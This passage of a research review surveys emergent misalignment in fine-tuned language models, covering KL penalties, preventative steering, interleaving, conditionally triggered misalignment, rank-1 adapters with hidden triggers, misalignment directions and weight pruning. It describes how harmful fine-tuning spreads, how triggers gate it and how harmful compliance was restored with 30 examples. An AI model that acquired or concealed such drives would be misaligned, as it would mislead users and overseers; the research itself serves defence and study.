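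Most of the model's resistance to copying came from two attention heads, which mainly lowered the score of the false word rather than raising the score of the true one. When the team multiplied the attention these heads gave to the false word by five, the true answer outscored the false one 50% of the time instead of 4%. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. Factual recall was therefore still present in the model, even though copying had overridden it almost every time.

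*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and the larger Pythia 6.9B. In the more modern Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were far less specialised. The same adjustment to GPT-2 also failed on subjects that were rare in the original dataset. Larger models may therefore have no small set of heads that determines which mechanism wins, but the losing mechanism can still survive. A model may contain the narrow habit even if it shows a general drive, or contain the drive even if it behaves well.

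### Forcing a model to learn the narrow habit

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of competing solutions to emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbance better. Soligo and Turner had described the experiment earlier in a research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*.

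After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Soligo and Turner first tried to narrow the behaviour by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When it made up a twelfth, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

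A KL penalty worked better. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as parallel examples in other fields, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. Training then minimised

L = L(bad medical advice) + λ · KL(original model, fine-tuned model), measured on the other fields

The first term falls as the model learns to give bad medical advice. The second rises if the model's predictions change in any other field. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. An ordinary network with no special modules can therefore learn a harmful habit that affects its behaviour in only one field.

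Soligo and Turner then compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds, all trained at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. To measure efficiency, they multiplied the learned weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each scale. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the general ones to reach their best loss, and that loss was still higher.

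To measure stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this turns the weights in a new direction without changing their norm. With ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original vector remains. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions.

Finally, they removed the KL penalty from the narrow models and continued training on medical advice alone. The steering vectors and the LoRA adapters both returned to the general solution.

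The model's return to the general solution after the penalty was lifted is the best evidence of the three. The efficiency test is biased towards the general solution, which was trained only to reduce the medical loss, while the narrow solution also had to satisfy a penalty. One reader made roughly this point in the comments on the update. But if the narrow solution had been a true minimum of the medical loss, the model would have stayed there after the penalty was lifted. The result does depend on the objective, since adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow.

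Training might also reach a narrow solution without any penalty. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a route by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate again. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on general questions. This is modest evidence that no such route exists, because changing the schedule tests only a few of the paths training could take.

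In the research update, some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but did so when their learned weights were scaled up. These models had learned the general drive too weakly for it to show. Scaling up the weights of models trained with the stronger penalty produced no misalignment.

Training repeatedly on a very small dataset also produced narrow misalignment. The datasets had about four examples for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. This looks like the memorising side of the threshold in grokking, with a larger adapter able to memorise more, but Soligo and Turner did not test that explanation. The resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

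### Why the general rule may fit better

The general rule reaches a lower loss on medical questions, which is odd because both rules call for the same answer there. One explanation, from the discussion under the research update, is that the narrow rule needs a gate, a circuit that detects whether a question is medical, and any error in the gate adds a lot to the loss.

Suppose the general rule gives the bad training answer a probability of 60% on every question, for an average loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Suppose the narrow rule does the same on 19 questions out of 20 but misclassifies the twentieth as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 2%. The loss on that question is 3.91, which raises the average to 0.68. A narrow rule that recognizes medical questions 95% of the time therefore has a loss a third higher than the general rule's.

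One commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another replied that the gate could raise the loss without failing outright. Asked about a pain in the jaw, a model might be 95% sure that the question is medical and hedge accordingly. In the example, the probability of the bad answer would be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 57%, and the loss on that question would rise by only a tenth. The general rule avoids even this small increase, and nothing in purely medical data favours the narrow habit.

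If the gate makes the narrow habit hard to learn, an easier gate should make the habit easier to learn. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* offers some evidence for this. In its experiments, strange system prompts preceded the harmful training examples and gave the model an unmistakable cue. The resulting models were less broadly misaligned, but they still misbehaved within the training domain or whenever the strange prompt was present.

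### Defences that change the competition

To prevent the general drive, a developer can penalize it during training or remove the need for it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

Unlike Soligo and Turner, they applied their KL penalty to the harmful training examples themselves, so it hinders learning the narrow task as well as any spread. A related method penalises feature-space distance, the squared difference between the original and fine-tuned models' residual streams at every fifth layer.

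Preventative steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it is prompted to be evil and when it is prompted to be helpful. With the direction already added, the model can produce the harmful training answers without its weights having to change to produce that direction. Inoculation prompting does something similar, using a system prompt during training to tell the model that it is an evil assistant.

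Interleaving mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into the harmful data. In the selected version, the team chose examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does. (This is a gap in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.) Each example gets a score of

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_mis is the average loss of several misaligned models on the answer, L_aligned is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, while one with losses of 1.05 and 1.0 scores about 0.05. The first is more useful because a model with the general drive predicts it badly. The team never used misaligned models trained on the dataset they were defending against, and they filtered out refusals, which had made the models less coherent.

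The table averages results over the four harmful datasets for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Interleaving used 5% extra data. "Narrow task" is the rate of misaligned answers within the training domain, so a high figure means the model still learned the behavior in the training data. The last three columns give accuracy on harmless tasks: algebra in which the operators have swapped meanings, questions in Faroese, and school mathematics, which a smaller model learned by reinforcement learning. A dash marks a combination the team did not report.

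| Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow task | Swapped operators | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Feature-space distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
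| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% | – |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it halved performance on the narrow task and stopped the model from learning the swapped operators. It did not harm performance on Faroese, so how much it would harm performance on realistic tasks is uncertain. The feature-space penalty changed almost nothing across a hundredfold range of strengths, which suggests that all of them were too weak to have much effect.

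Preventative steering was the most effective method against broad misalignment but the worst for reinforcement learning. The mathematics model's accuracy fell from 66% to 38%. One likely reason is that the model has to write its own answers in reinforcement learning, and it writes bad ones under strong steering.

Selected interleaving was the only method in the table that cut broad misalignment to about 1% and left the narrow task intact. It was weaker on a 32-billion-parameter model, where 5% extra data reduced broad misalignment from 30% to 4.5%. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

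The preventative steering results at 32 billion parameters also bear on why the harmful features strengthen. If the model learns to give bad answers through a malicious persona, supplying that persona from outside should leave little else to learn. Steering cut bad medical answers from 64% to 3% and bad legal answers from 31% to 1%, but insecure code only from 57% to 46%. The model therefore seems to learn bad advice mostly through the evil direction, and insecure code largely without it. This evidence is not decisive, because a strong enough push along the evil direction would also activate features that merely overlap with it.

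### A third outcome between habit and drive

When the data include harmless examples, training can also produce a drive that is broad in content but appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt that required answers in a Python template, the same model's misalignment rate was 25%. Under the same prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still had a rate of 22%.

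The content of these answers went well beyond insecure code. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. So the model did learn to gate its behavior on fishing, but it gated a general drive rather than a habit of poisoning fish.

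This result also qualifies one of the original controls, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes and training did not seem to make the model misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

It also casts some doubt on interleaving as a cure. Kaczér and colleagues asked their general questions in three formats, which makes it somewhat less likely that they missed a broad drive, but not in medical, legal or security contexts. An interleaved model that gives bad medical advice might have a narrow habit, or it might have a broad drive that medical contexts activate. We can't tell which from the narrow-task figures, because they count misaligned answers to questions like the training ones.

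### From a cheaper solution to a spreading drive

The experiments show that the general solution can be more efficient than the narrow one. We need further assumptions about pretraining and data to conclude that a harmful drive will therefore spread.

How small a change the general solution needs depends on what pretraining has already built. Soligo and Turner measured the norm of the fine-tuning change, and a small change is enough if the model already has a direction for misbehaving in general. Their later finding that the general direction influences predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one fits this explanation. If pretraining had produced an equally strong direction for incompetent doctors, fine-tuning might have settled on the narrow habit. A direct test would repeat the comparison on models with different pretraining data. Soligo and Turner leave open how pretraining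 produces such a broad concept of misbehaviour.

The inference also assumes that there is only one general solution. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction. Li and colleagues found evidence against this in Olmo. They also found that the similarity between directions depends heavily on the format of the data. In a Qwen model, the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.80. When the team rewrote the aesthetic preferences as code, the similarity to medical advice fell to −0.12. Even bad medical advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original version. The comparison of the general and narrow solutions used medical advice in ordinary question-and-answer form, so its result may not hold for other kinds of data.

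Cheapness also leaves open how far the drive spreads, given that harm fades on prompts less like the training data.

The assumption about data matters most in practice. Training can settle on the general rule when no example penalises it, but even a few well-chosen examples can prevent this. The results seem to conflict. Soligo and Turner still saw broad misalignment when five-sixths of the data was good advice. But Kaczér and colleagues greatly reduced it with 5% extra data, and Dubiński and colleagues nearly eliminated it on the standard questions with 10% ordinary conversation.

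Part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted, since the 7-billion-parameter model with random interleaving still gave 4.4% misaligned answers after training on medical advice. How hard the gate is to learn may explain much of the rest. Insecure code looks nothing like ordinary conversation, so a model can easily tell when to misbehave, whereas bad medical advice closely resembles good financial advice. GPT-4o is also a stronger model and may learn gates more easily. Testing this would require training the same model on each mixture separately.

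Finally, further training can still undo a solution that withstands noise in its weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of that effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After the team evened out the lengths, training could misalign and realign the models repeatedly, and a model's state depended largely on its most recent data.

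If the gate is the hardest part of a narrow habit to learn, the network's design could affect whether training settles on the narrow habit or the general drive. A model that already sorts its inputs by subject has part of the gate built in, which might make a narrow habit easier to learn. The fish recipes suggest a limit to this, because a built-in gate could just as well control a general drive.

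## Does a small adapter keep a harmful behaviour small?

LoRA puts everything a model learns in fine-tuning into an adapter, a few new matrices that can be very small. A developer can mostly rely on removing the adapter to remove a harmful behaviour, but can't rely on the adapter's small size to keep that behaviour within the subject of the training data.

### Unplugging the adapter

Hu and colleagues start training with A set to random numbers and B set to zero, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Because training never changes W, an operator can switch the adapter off, as long as the server keeps BA separate from W. For GPT-3, a typical adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

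Switching off the adapter restores the original weights, but harmful answers the model has already written stay in the context, and context alone can change behaviour. When Li and colleagues put eight questions with evil answers in front of each prompt, models with no harmful fine-tuning began to give harmful answers. A test therefore needs a new conversation to isolate the effect of switching off the adapter.

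While the adapter is on, it acts on every input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) shows this with harmless adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medical questions. Each adapter worked best in its own field, and in other fields it often made the model perform worse than with no adapter.

### Harmful advice as a test case

The first open models with emergent misalignment were awkward to study because even the clearest case, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33%. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues built cleaner test cases by pairing ordinary questions with harmful answers about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Rank-32 adapters trained on this data made a Qwen model of the same size give misaligned answers to general questions 18 to 39% of the time, and over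 99% of its answers were coherent.

The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though it was weaker in Gemma. The misaligned answers also went beyond the subject of the training data. For example, 90% of those from the extreme-sports model had nothing to do with sport.

The team then looked for the smallest change that would still cause broad misalignment. They trained one rank-1 adapter at layer 24 of 48 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It modified the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. The adapter has about 19,000 parameters, calculated from the model's dimensions. The misalignment rate was 9.5% with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

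A low-rank adapter can still have a large effect, because rank limits how many directions an adapter can write along but not how far it can push the model along them. LoRA multiplies the adapter's update, BA, by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the developer chooses. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced the rank-1 result on the same model with an α of 256, which gives a factor of 256. Its rank-32 adapters used an α of 64, which gives a factor of 2.

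### How one direction reaches every topic

In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The adapter's output for an input x is

BAx = (a · x) b

The product a · x is a single number that sets the strength of the output, and the direction b is always the same. It seems odd that adding one fixed direction could make the model suggest a dangerous dose when asked about medicine and a fraud when asked about money.

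A small adapter can produce harmful answers about both medicines and frauds because it does not have to store either answer. It only has to add a direction to the stream that means something like "answer badly". The frozen layers that follow already contain the model's knowledge of medicines and frauds, and they combine the added direction with everything else in the stream, including the topic of the question, to produce a bad answer.

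How far the behaviour spreads depends on *a*. Each step of gradient descent moves *a* along the training inputs, so *a* comes to resemble a weighted average of them. That average includes features unrelated to the subject, such as a user asking for advice.

In this invented example, x has three numbers. The first is 2 if the user wants advice, the second is 1 if the text is medical, and the third is 1 if it is financial. Every training prompt asks for medical advice, so x is always (2, 1, 0) during training, which might produce a = (0.8, 0.4, 0). A narrow adapter would have a = (0, 2, 0). Suppose a harmful reply starts 4 points behind a helpful one and gains 2 points for each unit of a · x.

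| Prompt | x | a · x, learned | Harmful reply | a · x, narrow | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Financial advice | (2, 0, 1) | 1.6 | 31% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Summary of a medical text | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 3.9% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Summary of a financial text | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 1.8% |

Both adapters fit the training data equally well, but the learned one uses a much shorter vector, of length 0.89 instead of 2, because it draws on every feature the training prompts share. No training example penalises the learned adapter for responding to financial advice.

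Real adapters show a similar pattern. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on harmful answers from each of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). They then tested each adapter on all 12. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. It did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model tells the user what to do.

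Some of this difference may come from the test questions, since a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer than a request for advice does. But the team found the same pattern with artificial sequences, where they could directly control how similar the tasks and subjects were. The harm seems to depend more on the kind of request than on the topic.

A rank-1 adapter can also be selective. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes rank-1 adapters with hidden triggers, some responding to a common word and others to a numeric code at the end of a sentence. They do this even though each has only 22,528 parameters, so low rank does not itself force a behaviour to be broad. The breadth depends on whether training favours distinguishing one input from another.

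### Do different adapters use the same direction?

If the frozen network does most of the work, separately trained adapters might push it in the same direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had misaligned with nine rank-1 adapters. They extracted a misalignment direction from differences between average activations. The usual calculation is

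v = average h on misaligned answers − average h on aligned answers

where h is a residual stream vector. To ablate the direction, one scales v to length one and removes that component from each vector:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The direction was extracted from one fine-tuned model, but removing it also suppressed misalignment in models with higher-rank adapters and different harmful data. The adapters had only the frozen model in common, so the direction most likely originates there rather than in separate mechanisms learned by each adapter.

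Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the activation shifts that Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports adapters caused in the same 14-billion-parameter model. The three adapters scored 0.90 on an index of how much the shifts pointed in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

These datasets all consist of harmful advice, and the result does not extend to insecure code. When Li and colleagues removed their medical Olmo model's own direction, misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a similar test on a fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing its own medical direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing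 a code direction did not reduce it.

Drake and Eberstadt also point out that unrelated directions can have a high cosine because activations vary much more along some directions than others. They corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The cosine between the financial and sports directions then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair after whitening, medical advice and insecure code, had a cosine of only 0.27.

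Whitening does not explain the ablation results of Soligo, Turner and colleagues, because those measured behaviour rather than angles. Adapters trained on harmful advice probably share a direction that affects behaviour, at least within one model. But a developer could not rely on that direction to detect every harmful adapter, and removing it may leave much of the behaviour. In Nadaf's experiments, removing a whole subspace from a misaligned model's activations as it ran eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

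### Two adapters that specialised

The nine-adapter model also provides the best evidence that an adapter can partly contain harmful learning. A rank-1 adapter is easy to inspect because it computes one number, a · x, at each token. From these numbers and related experiments, Soligo and colleagues concluded that six of the adapters contributed to general misalignment, while two specialised in misalignment within the training domain.

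All the adapters learned from the same narrow dataset, but some of the harmful learning still ended up in separate parts that a developer could find and switch off. Perhaps the other adapters supplied a general push towards bad answers, so the remaining errors on the training data were specific to the subject. Two adapters could then lower the loss by learning those specifics.

This containment is of limited use to a developer because the two specialised adapters hold the less worrying part of the behaviour. Switching them off would leave the six that misalign the model generally. Switching off those six would be more useful, but the developer would first have to identify them, because the design doesn't assign roles in advance.

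An adapter's role may also depend on the other adapters, because an adapter in a later layer receives a residual stream that earlier adapters have already changed. An adapter that responds only to the training domain when all nine are on might respond differently when it is the only one on.

### Moving the direction into another model

If the frozen network contains most of what a harmful drive needs, a direction taken from one model might work in a related model without fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to the activations of another version that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, averaged over directions from three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size.

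The effect is small but not confined to one subject, since misaligned answers appeared on all eight test questions. The average leaves out a fourth training run, which produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to calculate a direction. The result also depends on which model receives the direction. In another injection test in the same study, the base model became misaligned but two instruction-tuned models resisted.

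Nadaf got a much larger effect without using a misaligned model. He gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations, collected across four subjects, defined a small subspace. Adding it to the unmodified model's activations raised the misalignment rate from zero to as much as 45%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

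This helps explain why 19,000 numbers are enough to misalign a model broadly. Deleting an unmerged adapter passes the relearning test because it leaves a model identical to one that never had the adapter. But that model still contains the reckless subspace, so another small adapter could misalign it again.

A direction that causes misalignment when added to a finished model can have the opposite effect during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from its misalignment direction. Misalignment afterwards rose from about 24% to 50%, but steering along random directions did not raise it. They suggest that training overcompensated for the steering. Preventative steering instead adds the harmful direction during training.

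### Does a lower rank make the harm narrower?

The same study varied the rank of adapters trained on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. Broad misalignment was most common at rank 1 and almost disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

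| Rank | Drake and Eberstadt, insecure code | Nghiem and colleagues, average of several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | – |
| 4 | – | 7% |
| 8 | 7.4% | – |
| 16 | – | 23% |
| 32 | 5.1% | – |
| 64 | 1.3% | – |
| 128 | – | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 17–37% |

In the last column, the rank rows are averages over the insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophancy datasets. The full fine-tuning figure is a range over separate runs on two other datasets, one of harmful professional advice and one of harmful financial advice. Most of the rank results in both columns come from a single training run per setting.

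Drake and Eberstadt explain their trend by capacity. A rank-1 adapter has too little capacity for a separate circuit that writes flawed code, so training lowers the loss most easily by strengthening a harmful persona the model already has. With more capacity, training can build the separate circuit. Their activation measurements fit this account. The average shift in activations had a cosine of +0.17 with the misalignment direction at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

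Misalignment fell with rank even among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. The trend therefore isn't just a result of the high-rank models answering more often in code, which the study did not count as misaligned. But it may be specific to large models, since misalignment in Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

The type of data probably explains some of the disagreement. A model that learns to give bad medical advice is already close to giving bad advice in general, so extra capacity may help it learn more of the same behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt got 22% misalignment from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Insecure code is further from everyday advice, so a separate circuit may be the better solution if the model has room for one. Even for insecure code, full fine-tuning is not a reliable safeguard, because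 it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

Nghiem and colleagues also found that as the adapter's rank rose from 4 to 128, the misalignment rate rose fourfold, but the direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations barely changed. In their models, rank seems to have affected the strength of the drive more than its type. A developer who doesn't know how a model will generalise from a dataset cannot choose a rank that will keep the harm narrow.

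### Placement and merging

An adapter's position in the network limits which computations it can affect, but not the topics on which it can change the model's behaviour. An adapter at layer 24 cannot change what earlier layers compute for the same token. However, every later layer can use the adapter's output, and shared attention heads can carry that output to later tokens.

The choice of matrix may matter as much as the choice of layer. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that adapter updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream, including the MLP down-projection, concentrate in a few output directions, so a high-rank adapter may use little of its rank on these matrices. It also found that changes to the MLP's up-projection, which works on internal activations, had little effect on the model. But the trigger adapters described earlier work from an up-projection, so it is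 not a safe place to put unwanted learning.

Merging replaces W with the sum W + BA, which saves a little computation each time the model runs. Apart from rounding, the merged model computes the same outputs, so the harm spreads as far as before. But the harmful change is no longer in a separate module, so someone who has only the merged model can't simply detach it. If they also had the original model, they could recover BA by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones, as long as nobody had trained the merged model further.

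A developer can also merge several adapters by adding them all to W, but the effects are hard to predict. Nadaf summed four adapters, each trained on harmful data from a different domain. Three of the four adapters each raised the probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the sum did. This does not show that the sum was less harmful, because an adapter trained on harmless data from four domains raised that probability by almost the same amount.

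Merging can make removing an adapter dangerous. To test whether good data could repair their models, Askin and colleagues merged the harmful adapter into the base weights and trained a new adapter on good answers. This brought misalignment close to zero for most combinations of subject and task, whichever task had caused the harm. But the good behaviour depended on the new adapter, so removing it would bring back the misaligned model.

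## Can a harmful drive be pinned to a few components and blocked there?

A developer can detach an adapter because someone built it as a separate part. Attention heads, single weights and features are harder to separate from the rest of the network, but a drive could still depend on only a few of them. A developer might then switch them off or stop fine-tuning from changing them. Researchers have found small sets of heads, weights and features that matter a great deal to emergent misalignment. In the most thorough attempt to block a set of features during training, misalignment nearly disappeared, then came back when training continued.

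### Three attention heads in common

Fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful advice often shifts a model's activations in similar directions, but different components could produce the same shift. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components. They used LoRA to fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice.

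The main tool was activation patching, in which a researcher runs two models on the same text, copies an activation from one into the other, and lets the computation continue. The researcher can copy from a misaligned model into the original to see what a component can cause, or in the other direction to see how much of the misalignment depends on that component.

To rank the heads, Haseeb and Tahir needed a quick measure of misalignment inside the network. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated a misalignment direction v from average activations on 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied one head's output at a time into the original model and gave the head a score of

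R = cos(h′, v) − cos(h, v)

where h is the original model's residual stream at layer 23, on the last token of the prompt, and h′ is the same vector after the copying. A high score means that this head alone turns the stream towards the misalignment direction.

They scored all 368 heads before layer 23 and kept the top five for each model. Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 appeared in all three lists. That much overlap would almost never happen by chance, but all three models started from the same weights, and a head that writes strongly to layer 23 might score well after any fine-tuning. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between circuits for unrelated tasks. Ranking the heads of a model trained on harmless advice would show how much of the overlap has to do with misalignment.

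The behavioural test is more informative. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's five selected heads with those of the same heads in the original model, given the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set. Each model gave 16 answers to each of nine prompts.

| Training data | No change | Five selected heads restored | Random heads restored |
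|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did, and the answers were no less coherent. The evidence is weakest for the medical model, where the gap between selected and random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2).

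Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model to another. This time they compared the probabilities a model assigned to fixed misaligned and aligned answers. Resetting the three heads to their original outputs weakened the preference for misaligned answers. Using outputs from a model trained on a different subject recovered between 59% and 119% of the lost preference, depending on the pair of models. The heads therefore seem to do similar work in all three models, though the researchers did not test the swap while the models wrote freely.

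The test used only nine prompts and one 3-billion-parameter model, and each misaligned model came from a single training run. All the answer pairs that defined the directions came from the medical model, yet the replacement affected that model least. A head's output also depends on its input from earlier layers, so restoring the output undoes any upstream change that passes through the head. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed the heads themselves very little. Between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned, so other components must carry part of the drive.

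### A few weights among billions

A head contains many thousands of weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for individual weights instead. They first studied compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for malware. This is closer to a skill than to a drive, but they later applied the same method to emergent misalignment.

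They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken model and gave each weight w a score of

I = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on those answers. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, for example, scores −0.1, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answers less likely. The team listed the weights whose deletion would raise the loss most, struck off any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

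Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. Deleting weights chosen using one type of harmful answer, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. Attempts to delete factual knowledge did not isolate it as cleanly.

The separation seems to develop during alignment training. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights from successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, with refusals disabled and a loss of at most 5 points allowed on trivia questions. The deletions reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after instruction tuning and by 83.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers to others. How modular a network is with respect to harm may therefore depend as much on its training as on its architecture.

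The deletion had side effects on nearby topics, raising Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmless financial questions from 2% to 70%. The weights are also few but spread across many layers. Deleting the relevant weights in only five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal. For harmful answers, Llama needed deletions in half its layers to match the full deletion, and no run of layers up to half the network matched it in either Qwen model. A drive with this structure would be localised in that it depends on a small, identifiable set of weights, but a developer could not deal with it by replacing a layer or two.

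Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by deleting weights before the harmful fine-tuning, rather than repairing the model afterwards. They identified the important weights in models already fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, deleted those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned it on the bad advice. The pruned models learned to give bad advice in the training domain about as well as unpruned ones, but gave fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of advice also protected against misalignment from another. Deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect.

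Deleting the weights behind harmful compliance only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, so the two depend largely on different weights. The common mechanism for writing harmful content is not the source of the drive.

Because the harmful training came after the deletion, this experiment is a mild relearning test, and the pruned models did fairly well on it. Harmful compliance was easier to restore after pruning. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought much of it back, although a judge model rated the resulting answers as less useful to a malicious user than those of unpruned models.

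### From features that change to features that cause

A developer can also block features found by sparse autoencoders, but has to choose among a great many of them. Wang and colleagues steered only with the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most. Yet a feature can change a lot without affecting the model's behavior, so such a shortlist may miss the features that affect it most.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated causes more directly, using only the misaligned model. They took a GPT-style model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and sampled it until they had 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, each pair from the same prompt. For each feature they then estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the feature went back to its average level. The estimate at one token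 is

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

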